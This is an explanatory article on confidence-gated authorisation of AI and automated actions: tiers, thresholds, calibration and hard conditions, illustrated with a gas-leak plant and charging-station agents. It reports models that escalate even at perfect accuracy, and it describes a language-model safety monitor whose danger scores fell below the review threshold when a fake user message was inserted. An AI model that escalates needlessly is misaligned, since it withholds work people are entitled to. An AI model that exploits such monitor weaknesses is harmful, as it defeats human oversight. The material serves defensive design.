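# Confidence-gated authorisation of safety-critical AI actions: designing the tiers and setting the thresholds

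## What a confidence-gated governor does

A confidence-gated governor is the part of an automated system that decides what may happen to an action after a model proposes it. It can record the proposal without acting on it, refer it to a person, or carry it out. The choice depends mainly on a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 meant to be the probability that the proposed action is warranted. Roboticists call much the same arrangement confidence-gated autonomy, builders of software agents call it approval gates, and process engineers have long used it in the form of alarms and automatic trips.

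The governor is separate from the model that proposes actions. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review of models that control machines, gives the reason: the likelihood a model assigns to an action does not guarantee that the action is safe. A model can rate an action as very likely right based on an outdated sensor reading.

### The decision loop

The loop is easiest to follow in an invented case. A plant runs a model over its gas detectors, line pressures and wind readings. When the model suspects a gas leak, the system can log the suspicion, warn the operator in the control room, or close the valve that feeds the line. One pass through the loop goes like this:

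1. The model proposes an action. Methane at one detector climbs while the line pressure falls, and the model proposes closing the valve.
2. A scoring step attaches a confidence score, here 0.86. If the score means what it should, about 86 in 100 proposals like this one have a real leak behind them.
3. The governor checks the hard conditions, the requirements that must hold whatever the score is. At this plant the detector must have passed its latest self-test and nobody may be working on the valve. If either condition fails, the governor does not close the valve, even at a score of 0.99, and the proposal goes to the operator.
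4. The governor compares the score with its thresholds. A threshold is the score at which the decision changes. This plant has two, at 0.30 and 0.80, picked here only for illustration.
5. The governor acts on the result. Below 0.30 it logs the suspicion. From 0.30 up to 0.80 it warns the operator, and from 0.80 upwards it closes the valve. In every case it records the score and the decision, and a technician later adds whether there was a leak.

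The three outcomes in the last step (observe, warn and act) are called tiers, and each permits a different level of consequence. Escalation means passing a decision to a person instead of executing it.

Or's warehouse robot shows how a hard condition works without a score. The robot moves at 1.2 metres per second, reacts after 0.25 seconds and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a 0.2-metre margin. If an obstruction cuts the clearance that the sensors can reliably confirm to 0.8 metres, the right decision is to block or change the movement, however confident the planner is. Or's five possible outcomes (authorise, modify, block, fall back, escalate) are a finer division than three tiers, but the comparison happens at the same place in the loop.

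*Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) describes a more elaborate governor for an agent that diagnoses and repairs faults at charging stations. At a confidence score of 0.90 or more, the agent makes the repair and logs it. Between 0.85 and 0.90, it makes the repair and notifies the operator. Between 0.70 and 0.85, it recommends the repair and waits up to four hours for approval. Between 0.50 and 0.70, it refers the fault to a person and provides the full context, and below 0.50 it refers the fault to a human expert. The agent cannot take some actions at any score, such as those on emergency stops and high-voltage contactors.

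### Two designs with one form

The charging agent acts alone only when it has strong grounds to think its repair will clear the fault, and the gas-leak system operates the valve only when it has strong grounds to think gas is escaping. In both systems, the score estimates the probability that the proposed action is warranted, although people tend to discuss the first as a matter of trust in AI and the second as a matter of plant safety.

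The designs handle low scores differently. The charging agent's least certain cases go to the most expert people, because a faulty charger stays faulty until somebody fixes it. At the plant, a score of 0.05 nearly always means that nothing needs fixing, so it should just be logged. The consequences of holding back also differ. An agent that holds back takes up someone's time, whereas a protection system that holds back may leave gas escaping. Two governors with identical code can therefore need very different thresholds.

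### What raising a threshold does

Suppose the plant has ten past proposals to close the valve, and technicians have established whether there was a leak in each case. The table shows the governor's decision on each proposal at four possible thresholds for the act tier.

| Case | Score | Leak? | Act at 0.60 | Act at 0.80 | Act at 0.90 | Act at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | yes | closed | closed | closed | closed |
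| 2 | 0.94 | yes | closed | closed | closed | missed |
| 3 | 0.92 | no | false | false | false | left open |
| 4 | 0.88 | yes | closed | closed | missed | missed |
| 5 | 0.83 | yes | closed | closed | missed | missed |
| 6 | 0.76 | no | false | left open | left open | left open |
| 7 | 0.71 | yes | closed | missed | missed | missed |
| 8 | 0.64 | no | false | left open | left open | left open |
| 9 | 0.45 | yes | missed | missed | missed | missed |
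| 10 | 0.20 | no | left open | left open | left open | left open |
| Coverage | | | 80% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Executed error rate | | | 3 of 8 (38%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| Missed actions | | | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

A false action is an unwarranted action that the governor executes, such as closing a valve when there is no leak. A missed action is a warranted action that the governor does not execute, though the operator may still take it. Every missed action in this table scored above 0.30, so each would at least have produced a warning. Coverage is the share of proposed actions that the governor executes without human involvement. The executed error rate is the share of those actions that were wrong, so its denominator shrinks as the threshold rises.

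Raising the threshold can never increase coverage or reduce the number of missed actions, but it can move the executed error rate in either direction. The rate falls only if the cases that drop out were wrong more often than the executed cases as a whole, as happens between 0.60 and 0.80. Between 0.80 and 0.90, the two cases that drop out were both real leaks and the false action at 0.92 stays in, so the rate climbs from 20% to 33%. With ten cases, that rise is an accident of small numbers, but with thousands it would be a sign that the model goes wrong where its scores are highest. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses this relationship to test the score itself, on the basis that coverage should fall and accuracy among the executed cases should rise as the threshold rises.

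Confidence gating reduces errors much more on some real data than on others. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) tested it with a classifier that labels human activities. On EGO4D, a set of first-person recordings, the classifier was wrong 36.5% of the time when every prediction was executed. Executing only the most confident tenth cut the error rate to 19.9%. That is a large improvement, but about one executed prediction in five was still wrong, and nine cases in ten had to be handed to something or someone else. On GTEA, a harder set with 20 activities where the classifier was right about 46% of the time, gating barely helped. With half the video frames removed, 56% of executed predictions were wrong, the same as the baseline.

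The choice of threshold mattered far more in this work than the choice of uncertainty measure. Swapping one simple measure for another changed accuracy on EGO4D by less than half a percentage point. In a simulation of a robot steering through a narrow passage, the collision rate rose from 0.072 to 0.352 as the threshold was loosened to allow more manoeuvres. The simulation was deliberately crude (three possible manoeuvres, assigned arithmetically from the activity labels), so the size of the effect should not carry over to a physical robot.

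The executed error rate deserves the closest attention of the quantities in the table, because no one reviews these decisions before they take effect. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes it as the risk of a "silent" failure, an error in a case that the system has accepted. A designer can limit this rate and seek the highest coverage, or fix the coverage and seek the lowest error. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) treats these as two separate problems. In the ten cases, a 20% limit on executed errors and a 50% coverage target both give a threshold of about 0.80. In general they give different thresholds, so someone has to decide whether the error limit or the coverage target is the requirement.

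The table leaves out leaks that the model misses entirely, because it contains only proposals and these leaks produce none. No choice of threshold can fix this. *Leak / gas detection*, guidance from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists among the hazards leaks that go undetected because of the weather or the position of a sensor.

Ten cases are also too few to judge calibration, the agreement between scores and observed frequencies. If scores are calibrated, about 90% of actions scored 0.9 prove warranted. Uncalibrated scores can still be useful. If every score in the table were halved, the order of the cases would stay the same, and the plant could find thresholds that give exactly the same trade-off. But at a threshold of 0.80 the governor would now execute nothing, because the highest score would be 0.485. The plant can therefore set thresholds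 from past results if the scores rank the cases well, but it needs calibrated scores to calculate thresholds from probabilities.

### Chow's rule and the plant alarm

The statistical side of the idea began with machines that read characters. Chow (1957) treated recognition as a decision problem, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. His later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), described an optimum rule for rejection and the general relation between error and rejection rates, in which a system that may decline more often can make fewer errors. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out a two-class form of the rule. The classifier answers if one class has a probability above 1 − c and otherwise declines, where c is the penalty for declining and the penalty for an error is 1. If c is 0.2,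 the classifier answers only when one class has a probability above 0.8.

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of image classification from several remote sensors, showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), describes renewed interest in the subject as machine learning was later applied to decisions with serious consequences. Much of the current vocabulary, including "coverage", comes from this line of work, known as selective prediction.

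Industrial protection arrived at the same three tiers separately. HSE's guidance *Control systems* describes systems that log the state of a plant, alarms that call for an operator's timely action, and trips that return equipment to a safe state when a measurement passes a set point. It also advises against raising alarms for events that don't merit an operator's attention, some of which may be better logged, as in the observe tier. Gas detectors had explicit levels early on. A 1980 American Petroleum Institute (API) report put the warning at 25% of the lower explosive limit, the lowest concentration that will carry a flame, and the shutdown at 60 to 75%.

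### Why agents made the question pressing

A classifier like Chow's produces a label for something else to use. A language model on its own produces text, which a person can read and ignore. But when the model can call tools (functions that send an email, delete a file, make a payment or command a device), its output is the action. If nothing checks the output first, a mistake has already had its effect by the time anyone reads it.

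*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) points out that every tool call contains a decision about escalation, because the agent could have asked a person instead. The study tested when eight models escalate. Each model received cases from records of human decisions, such as hotel cancellations and loan applications, and was told how accurate a simple prediction rule was on cases of that type. It then made a prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The accuracy at which a model escalates half the time is its implicit threshold. GPT-5-mini's was 53%. Llama 3.3 70B's fitted threshold was above 100%, which means that on the fitted line the model escalates more than half its cases even at perfect accuracy. Size and family did not predict a model's threshold. The models made only yes-or-no predictions about recorded cases, and they might behave differently when controlling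 physical equipment. Still, an organisation that swaps one model for another may unknowingly change its escalation threshold by tens of percentage points.

Builders have responded by putting the decision outside the model. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), most production systems let a person inspect a proposed action before every consequential step, after it, or only when a risk signal appears. A textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), reduces the last arrangement to a single rule: an action is escalated if its estimated probability of success is below a threshold, it is irreversible, or its cost exceeds the agent's spending limit. The second and third conditions are hard, but the first depends on a threshold, and the rule doesn't specify how to set it.

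### Three questions to ask of any threshold

The meaning of a threshold of 0.80 depends on the quantity it is compared with, such as a calibrated probability, a raw model output, or a physical measurement. The offshore warning level of 25%, for example, is a percentage of an explosive concentration, not a 25% chance of a leak. Scales can differ even among uncertainty scores for one classifier, so Gaus and colleagues compared scoring methods at equal coverage rather than equal thresholds.

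It also matters who chose the threshold, because that person accepted the errors it lets through and may not have been in a position to accept them. The plant's owner may have weighed the consequences of a false shutdown against those of a leak, a regulator may have set a limit, or an engineer may have typed in a round number. Or nobody may have chosen it, as with the implicit thresholds of language models.

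The evidence supporting a threshold's value also matters. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) is a fairly good example. It tested a system that grants an agent permissions according to a model's confidence, with stricter cutoffs for riskier permissions, and compared six sets of cutoffs. Before the experiments began, the researchers set a standard that a deployable set must meet, including a precision of at least 0.90. The cutoffs were round numbers, such as 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but a set could fail the standard. The charging-station paper defines the threshold for acting alone as the lowest score that keeps failures within a target rate, then lists 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50 as the boundaries used "in practice" without showing the calculation that produced them. Even values in long use may lack a documented justification. HSE commissioned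 its *Review of alarm setting for toxic gas and oxygen detectors* partly because of a lack of information on the rationale behind the alarm levels.

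## Sorting actions into tiers and fixing what confidence cannot override

A confidence threshold of 0.80 may suit closing the gas valve but be reckless for reopening it. The designer therefore has to establish what the system can do, and what each action could damage, before choosing any thresholds. The designer can then group the actions into classes that each share one set of thresholds, and define the hard conditions that apply whatever the confidence score.

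### Listing and rating the actions

The list should include every action the system can take, even those nobody expects it to propose. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which ranks agents by the role they leave to the user, asks how agents that seek approval only for consequential actions can recognise such an action if the user has not specified it. A complete list mostly avoids this problem because a person has already judged which actions are consequential.

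Each entry should be an action, not a device or a tool. "Operate the valve" covers both opening and closing it, which carry opposite risks. Size can matter too, so payments of £10 and £10,000 may need separate entries.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a draft framework for judging the advice that language models give to plant operators, proposes a useful format for the entries. Each record contains the action and its parameters, the diagnosis behind it, the evidence, the checks already made, the system's authority and confidence, and the means of reversing the action or falling back if it fails. The format separates the diagnosis from the action because a model can correctly identify a loss of cooling in a reactor and still recommend a step that breaks procedure or relies on a suspect flow measurement.

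The designer then rates each action for harm, reversibility and the time available. Harm needs two ratings, since a governor can err by acting and by holding back. For the plant, the ratings might look like this:

| Action | Harm if the system wrongly does it | Harm if it wrongly holds back | Can anyone undo it? | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log a suspected leak | Almost none | A gap in the record | Yes | Hours |
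| Warn the operator | A distraction | The operator learns of a leak late | Not the lost attention | Minutes |
| Close the feed valve | Lost production | Gas keeps escaping | Yes, after an inspection | Minutes |
| Reopen the feed valve | Gas feeds a leak that nobody has found | A longer shutdown | Not if the gas ignites | Hours |
| Mute a detector | A later leak goes unseen | Nuisance alarms continue | Yes, but not a leak missed meanwhile | Hours |

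Closing a valve and reopening it belong in different tiers because a wrong closure costs money, while a wrong reopening could kill someone. There are also hours to get a person's approval before reopening, but little time before closing. Muting a detector belongs in the same tier as reopening because it also removes a protection, even though it looks trivial on a list of software functions.

An action described as reversible may have effects that can't be undone. The consultant Mohammed Cherifi designed the charging-station agent in *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* to save a station's state before a repair and restore it if a step fails. This restores the software, but it doesn't help a driver who has already left with an empty battery. Repetition can also make a harmless action harmful, a risk that rating each action separately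 would miss. Cherifi limits the agent to three similar actions in five minutes.

Asking a person for approval is a real option only if they can answer in time. If gas can build up to a dangerous level in five minutes and operators usually take ten to answer, a system that needs approval to close the valve will usually close it too late. For a broken charger, a four-hour wait may be acceptable.

Two actions belong in the same class if the owner would accept the same thresholds and hard conditions for both. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) sorts software agents' actions by effect into nine classes: read, summarise, transform, create, update, delete, export, delegate and administer. Actions that fit none of these go into a tenth class, "unknown". With more classes, each can match the harms more closely, but there are fewer past cases in each from which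 to set a threshold.

### Choosing the permitted outcomes

Three tiers are enough for the gas valve. Software agents often need more, because there are several ways of involving a person. Zhu and Wang use six outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens to the proposed call | Nearest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | The gateway refuses it and records the reason | Observe |
| Clarify | The gateway asks what the user meant | Warn |
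| Draft | The gateway stores the change for someone to review | Warn |
| Preflight | The gateway works out the impact and ties any approval to that exact call | Warn |
| Confirm | The gateway asks for explicit approval | Warn |
| Execute | The gateway runs it | Act |

The outcomes differ in kind, so they cannot simply be ranked by confidence score. An unclear request needs a clarifying question, while a clear request to delete records needs approval. If the system sends both to a person as "escalations", that person has to work out whether to clarify the request or approve it.

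The order of the checks matters more than the number of outcomes. Zhu and Wang's gateway first refuses anything outside the agent's fixed permissions. It refuses or splits conflicting requests, asks a question when confidence is low, and requires confirmation for high-risk effects regardless of confidence. A medium confidence score leads to a draft or a preflight check, and only a low-risk action with a high score runs immediately. The score measures certainty about what the user asked for, which is a narrower measure than the probability that the action is warranted. It can restrict the agent's permissions but not expand them.

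In 306 trials with language models on 34 synthetic tasks, the combined system executed no unsafe actions. It accepted unsafe proposals at rates between 9% and 27%, but all of them stayed drafts. Zhu and Wang rightly count these drafts as failures, since a tired reviewer could approve one and turn it into an action. They could remove the unsafe drafts only by giving up a substantial amount of useful work.

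A tier determines what happens to one proposed action, whereas an autonomy level limits what the whole system may do for now. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces autonomy scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for undersea teleoperation, and cites the SAE levels of driving automation as a later example. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, uses levels A0 to A4 for a trading agent. These labels do not carry over to other scales. The scale in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) runs from A1 to A5, and the one used by Misra and colleagues stops at A2.

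| Scale | Meaning of A1 | Meaning of A3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shajari | The agent proposes an order, and someone else releases it | The agent places live orders up to a set value |
| *Separating Capability from Permission* | The agent carries out a bounded task when a person invokes it | The agent runs multi-step tasks under supervision, with approval, reversibility or mitigation required |
| Misra and colleagues | The model proposes bounded corrections for approval | No such level |

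Stating in a contract or safety case that "the system operates at A3" is meaningless without naming the scale. A level also needs a rule for lowering it. Shajari kept the model, its tools and its credentials fixed and moved the simulated market into conditions in which the agent had not been evaluated. The agent fell from A3 to A1, its largest permitted order dropped from $10,000 to $1,000, and it lost live trading until familiar conditions returned. Another test applied a cautious policy and a tolerant one to identical facts. The cautious policy gave A1, a $1,000 limit and no live trading, while the tolerant one gave A3, a $5,000 limit and live trading. These were scripted scenarios with a simulated broker, so they show that the mechanism follows its policy, not that either policy is good. They also show that evidence about a system cannot determine its level until an owner has decided how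 much risk to accept.

At the plant, each proposal should be subject to the stricter of the limits set by its class and by the current level. During commissioning, the owner might limit the whole system to warnings. Even at a confidence score of 0.97, the system would then warn the operator and leave the valve open.

### Defaults for what is missing

Governors have to handle unlisted actions, missing confidence scores and unanswered questions. If the designer has not chosen an outcome for these cases, the outcome will be whatever the code happens to do.

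The usual default is to refuse any unlisted action. Shajari's prototype denied a new kind of derivatives trade because no one had explicitly authorised it, and denied a known action when the agent applied it to options, which lay outside its scope. In a plant, refusal alone is not enough. If an updated model starts proposing to purge the line with nitrogen, the governor should block the purge and alert someone, because the proposal may mean that the model has detected something.

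Missing checks need their own value. In *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026), each mandatory check on an agent returns pass, fail or unknown, and unknown blocks the action just as fail does. An owner may omit a check as not applicable only if the policy records its scope and the reason. These rules are part of what Zabolotnii calls a Runtime Assurance Contract, a written policy that links the evidence available at each moment to what an agent may do next.

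A missing confidence score should trigger a warning by default. At the plant, any score below 0.30 only produces a log entry, so if the scoring program crashed during a real leak and the governor treated the missing score as 0, the operator would hear nothing. A missing score should not trigger an automatic closure either, because closure depends on evidence that the system no longer has.

Unanswered requests cause the most trouble. The charging agent waits up to four hours for approval of a repair it has recommended, but Cherifi does not specify what happens if no one answers in that time. Under Zabolotnii's contract, the system defers or stops if no qualified reviewer answers in time, and silence never counts as approval. Deferring means holding a safe state, which the designer still has to choose. For a database, the safe state is usually the one in which nothing changes, but at the plant,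 doing nothing leaves gas flowing towards a possible leak.

The plant's owner could authorise the system in advance to close the valve if a leak warning goes unanswered for two minutes, provided that the detector has passed its self-test and nobody is working on the valve. If someone is working on it, the system should alert a second person instead. Closing the valve in this way is a separate action with its own class and deadline, and it relies on the owner's authorisation rather than treating the operator's silence as consent. Zabolotnii concedes that blocking by default can also do harm, through delayed care, denied service or downtime.

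An approval can also become outdated if the agent alters the action after review or the facts change before the agent acts. Zabolotnii's contract ties each approval to the exact version of the action, the rules and the evidence that the reviewer saw. He tested this on 18 sequences of events. The full policy produced the intended outcome in all 18, while a variant that kept accepting old approvals and checks after a change did so in 13. Because he wrote both the policy and the sequences, the test checks consistency and does not estimate an error rate.

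### A worked design: the charging stations

Cherifi's system combines most of these elements. It adds three safety classes to five confidence bands, with cutoffs at 0.50, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90. Standard actions, such as retrying a connection or resetting a protocol, follow the bands. Elevated actions, such as ending a charging session, changing the power level or updating firmware, need a person's confirmation even at a high score. Only people may take critical actions, such as switching high voltage or overriding thermal protection. The agent also may not touch grid protection relays or the certificates that stations use to prove their identity. The top two bands therefore matter only for standard actions, where relying on a score is useful and carries little risk.

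Before each action, the verification procedure checks a list of safety rules, but it lets an action break a rule if an override condition applies. A rule with an override is therefore a hard condition only if the override is as strict as the rule. The paper is also inconsistent about its thresholds, so an implementer could follow it faithfully and build any of three versions. Under the confidence bands, a repair that scores 0.87 goes ahead and the operator receives a notice. The main algorithm sets the threshold at 0.90, so the same repair goes to a person. A sample repair script sets its own threshold at 0.85.

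The formula that the paper gives for acting alone, but never ties to its bands, is

θ* = the smallest θ for which Pr(repair fails | score ≥ θ) ≤ ε,

where ε is the failure rate that the owner will tolerate. This is a sound way to define one threshold, although the paper supplies no value of ε. The formula could in any case justify only the lowest score at which the agent acts alone, which is 0.85 in the bands. It has nothing to offer on whether 0.70 or 0.50 is the right point at which to change the kind of help. Those boundaries depend on what approval and expert time cost.

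The score mixes likelihood with consequence. It adds five signs in favour of a repair, such as past success and agreement between models, and subtracts five signs against it, such as an unfamiliar fault or a failed repair at that station within the last 24 hours. One of the five signs against is "safety criticality", which applies when the repair involves contactors, protection systems or the grid connection. The weights come from logistic regression on 2,000 past repairs. Temperature scaling then calibrates the scores by rescaling them all by one factor.

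The agent is barred from many of these repairs at any score, so the penalty can affect its freedom to act only on the rest. Suppose two repairs in the standard class are each 95% likely to work, and one of them involves the grid connection. The score works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where 95% is 2.94. If safety criticality subtracts 1, the result is 1.94, or a score of 0.87. The repair moves from "execute and log" to "execute and notify", which may be what the owner wants, but 0.87 is no longer the probability that it will work. Strong enough evidence can also outweigh the penalty. A standard repair that is 99% likely to work still scores 0.97 after the same subtraction, so it stays in the "execute and log" band, as it would without the grid connection. The outright ban, not the penalty, keeps the agent away from high-voltage contactors and protection relays.

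A lower score for repairs to safety parts would be justified if the regression found that such repairs fail more often. But the score would then reflect only how often they fail, not how much damage a failure does. Either way, the class should account for the damage, through a higher threshold or a required confirmation, and the score should estimate only how likely the repair is to succeed.

In a controlled test on 18,000 labelled incidents, the system resolved 78% without a person, with a false-positive rate of 3.8%. Of the unresolved incidents, half had a confidence score too low for the system to act, and 28% needed new hardware. Without the calibration step, diagnostic accuracy fell only from 87.6% to 87.1%, but autonomous resolution fell to 42.8% because most scores were then below the threshold. The share of incidents the system resolves alone therefore depends heavily on how its scores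 are scaled.

These figures should be treated with caution because Cherifi designed the system, founded the company that develops it and ran the evaluation himself. He recommends an independent evaluation. He chose the mix of faults for balance instead of taking it from a working network, and none of the results come from the field. The 3.8% false-positive rate is also hard to interpret because the paper does not specify what it is a percentage of. The false-positive rate cannot be the share of autonomous repairs that failed for every system in the comparison, since the traditional baseline resolves nothing autonomously and still has a rate of 42%. Without the denominator, the 3.8% cannot be compared with an error budget, which is the rate of wrong actions that an owner has decided to tolerate.

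### Weighted sums against hard conditions

The safety-criticality penalty shares a general problem with any governor that adds risk signals together: a good result on one signal can offset a bad result on another. Zabolotnii found this problem in the introductory example in a vendor's documentation, where the system quarantines a message if a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be a request for someone's credentials adds only 0.38 to the sum from that signal (0.45 × 0.85). If the other two signals are low, the system neither quarantines the message nor sends it for human review. Some hospital warning scores guard against this by letting a single extreme sign trigger a response whatever the total.

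Zabolotnii compares the two approaches and gives an exact condition for them to agree. Each of n risk signals fires (equals 1) if it has found a fault and equals 0 otherwise. The sum rule gives each signal a positive weight wᵢ and refuses the action when the total weight of the signals that fire reaches a positive threshold τ. The hard-condition rule refuses the action whenever any signal fires. If, for every signal, the set of cases includes one in which only that signal fires, then the two rules make the same decision on every case if and only if τ is no larger than the smallest weight.

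The proof takes three steps:

1. If no signal fires, the total is 0, which is below τ. Both rules allow the action, whatever the weights are.
2. Suppose τ is no larger than the smallest weight. If at least one signal fires, the total is at least that signal's weight, which is at least τ. Both rules refuse.
3. Suppose instead that τ is larger than some weight wⱼ. In the case where only signal j fires, the total is wⱼ, which is below τ. The sum rule allows the action and the hard-condition rule refuses it, so the rules disagree.

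Suppose that, at the plant, a person working on the valve has a weight of 0.6 and a failed detector self-test has a weight of 0.4. With a refusal threshold of 0.5, a failed self-test alone would not stop the valve from closing. With a threshold of 0.4 or less, either fault stops it, and the weights no longer affect the decision. A weighted sum therefore matches a set of hard conditions only when no signal can offset another. Adding more signals forces the threshold lower. If ten weights add up to 1, the smallest is at most 0.10, so the refusal threshold can be no higher than that.

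The proposition covers only signals that are 0 or 1, and Zabolotnii makes no claim about continuous or noisy ones. A probability such as 0.85 must first be converted to 0 or 1 with a cut-off, and choosing that cut-off brings back the ordinary problem of setting a threshold.

He tested the rules on file changes proposed by a coding agent. The 174 constructed cases were 87 faults and 87 harmless controls. Sixty-three of the faults required a block (for example, a path that escaped the permitted folder or a hidden password) and 24 required human review. Three signals covered forbidden locations, secrets and tampering with tests. With the vendor's example weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and its threshold of 0.6, the sum rule let through 56 of the 63 faults it should have blocked and all 24 that needed review. It caught the other seven only because each triggered two signals at once.

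With the best settings chosen in hindsight, the sum rule let through none of the 63 and gave the same result as the hard conditions in every case, including two false refusals among the controls. Zabolotnii tried 114 settings, combining six orderings of the weights with 19 thresholds. The 30 that matched the hard conditions were those with a threshold at or below the smallest weight, 0.25, as the proposition requires. So the experiment is no evidence that hard conditions detect more than a well-set sum. Their advantages are that they have no weights to set wrongly and that you can tell from a refusal which check failed, which you can't tell from a total.

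A first run let through seven of the 24 review cases. Zabolotnii then improved the detectors on the same cases, which helped both rules, before reporting zero. To see what the detectors would miss elsewhere, he had a coding model from a different company write 124 new cases from the stated policy, without access to his checks or earlier cases. The hard conditions and the tuned sum let through the same 35 of the 79 new faults.

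Zabolotnii reviewed all 35. Two were artefacts of the test set-up, and the checks refused them once he had corrected it. Eleven contained dummy passwords that the scanner ignores on purpose, and six weakened tests in a way that these checks were never meant to cover. Excluding these last 17 leaves 16 missed faults out of 62, or 26% (95% interval 17% to 38%). The 16 included passwords buried in connection addresses and settings that silently switched off whole groups of tests. No way of combining signals can catch a fault that produces no signal. The cases are single constructed examples, so 26% does not predict the miss rate in real code, but it is a better guide than the earlier zero to what a list of checks misses when someone else wrote the test.

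### May a score authorise an action?

Some researchers would go further and bar learned scores from authorising any action. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that a language model receives its owner's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's web page as one stream of text, and that an attacker can imitate anything in that stream that marks where a passage came from. Any filter that has learned to tell commands from data by their content can therefore be fooled, and training can make this rarer but cannot rule it out. They propose a gate that contains no language model. The language model picks an action from a finite list, a deterministic program allows or denies it, and a separate adapter carries it out.

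A deployment cited by Zabolotnii gives the argument some support. A language model scored each tool call for danger from 0 to 10, and any call that scored 3 or more waited for a person. When the system's builders inserted a fake message from the user, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the score fell below the threshold. The false claim of authority was in the same text that the monitor used to compute its score.

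The argument has limits, some of which Bhattarai and Vu state. Their guarantee covers only forbidden actions, so an agent permitted to send email can still send a harmful message. Their proof is a sketch, and it shows that a learned filter can fail but doesn't establish how often. It also assumes an adversary who controls some of the input. A plant model that reads its own gas detectors is less exposed to text from strangers, but a faulty detector can do similar damage if its false reading leads to a high score. That is a good reason to take the detector self-test from a source the model does not influence.

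The main objection to fixed rules is that they cannot account for situations their writers did not foresee. Cherifi argues that the hand-written rules of commercial charging platforms generalise poorly to new faults. In his tests, a rule-based system diagnosed 44.7% of incidents correctly and his model 87.6%. But diagnosis is part of proposing an action, and fixed rules can still determine whether a better model's proposals are authorised. When a fault is unfamiliar, his system lowers the confidence score and hands the case to a person. Rule-based platforms also report resolving up to 80% of issues remotely, close to his 78%, although he notes that their figure includes simple resets.

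The 16 faults that Zabolotnii's rules should have caught but missed are stronger evidence for the reply. A model that read the file changes directly might have noticed some of them, but his experiment did not include one, so the size of that benefit is unknown. A learned monitor that can only add refusals can help here without gaining any power to authorise. Zabolotnii favours this arrangement, in which low confidence may reduce what an agent can do but high confidence never waives a check.

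That formula leaves part of the dispute open. Suppose that every hard condition at the plant holds and the valve closes because the score rises from 0.79 to 0.81. Some designs likewise require every check to pass, but allow a check to be a score with a threshold. In such designs, the hard conditions define a set of permissible actions, and the score authorises actions within that set. Whether this is acceptable depends on the worst that could happen within the set if the score were wrong every time.

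A designer can test each class of action by supposing that the confidence score is stuck at 1.0. If a plant closed its gas valve on every proposal, it would lose a good deal of production and the operators would soon switch the system off, but nobody would be hurt as long as the hard conditions held. The owner can therefore reasonably let the score decide when to close the valve. If the plant reopened the valve on every proposal, it would eventually feed gas into a leak. For reopening, even a score of 1.0 should only prompt the operator to go and look.

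## Obtaining a confidence score that can bear a decision

A score that decides when the gas valve closes has to rank real leaks above false alarms, and its value has to match how often alarms with that score turn out to be real leaks. A score can do one of these well and the other badly, and the two problems have different remedies.

### Calibration and ranking

Calibration alone does not make a confidence score useful. If 70% of the plant's past proposals responded to a real leak, a program that scored every proposal 0.70 would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because the governor could not use the score to tell which proposals were more likely to be right. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make the same point with a constant score in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*.

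Discrimination is the ability to tell cases apart, usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen warranted action scores higher than a randomly chosen unwarranted one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The ten cases used earlier to compare thresholds contain six leaks and four false alarms, which make 24 pairs of one leak and one false alarm. The leak has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.71.

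The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n past cases into bins by score and averages the gaps between score and outcome:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of cases in bin m, accₘ is the share of them that proved warranted, and confₘ is their average score. Ten equal-width bins are common.

ECE weights each bin by its size, so it can be low even when the scores that pass the gate are badly calibrated. Suppose 200 of 10,000 past cases score about 0.995, but only 180 of those 200 prove warranted. In a bin of their own, they add 200/10,000 × |0.90 − 0.995|, or about 0.002, to the ECE. If the scores are right everywhere else, the total ECE is also about 0.002, which looks excellent. But a gate at 0.99 executes only those 200 cases and gets 20 of them wrong, a failure rate of 10% where the scores implied 0.5%.

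Wide bins can hide even this small error. Suppose the same bin, from 0.9 to 1.0, also holds 1,000 cases that score 0.93 on average and are warranted 95% of the time. The bin's average score is then 0.941 and its success rate is 0.942, so it adds almost nothing to the ECE. The gate at 0.99 still fails one time in ten. Lin and colleagues warn that the number and placement of bins can change which scoring method appears best.

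### Correcting the scale

If a score ranks cases well but is on the wrong scale, the designer can correct the scale afterwards. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2017, divides the model's raw outputs by a single number before converting them to probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

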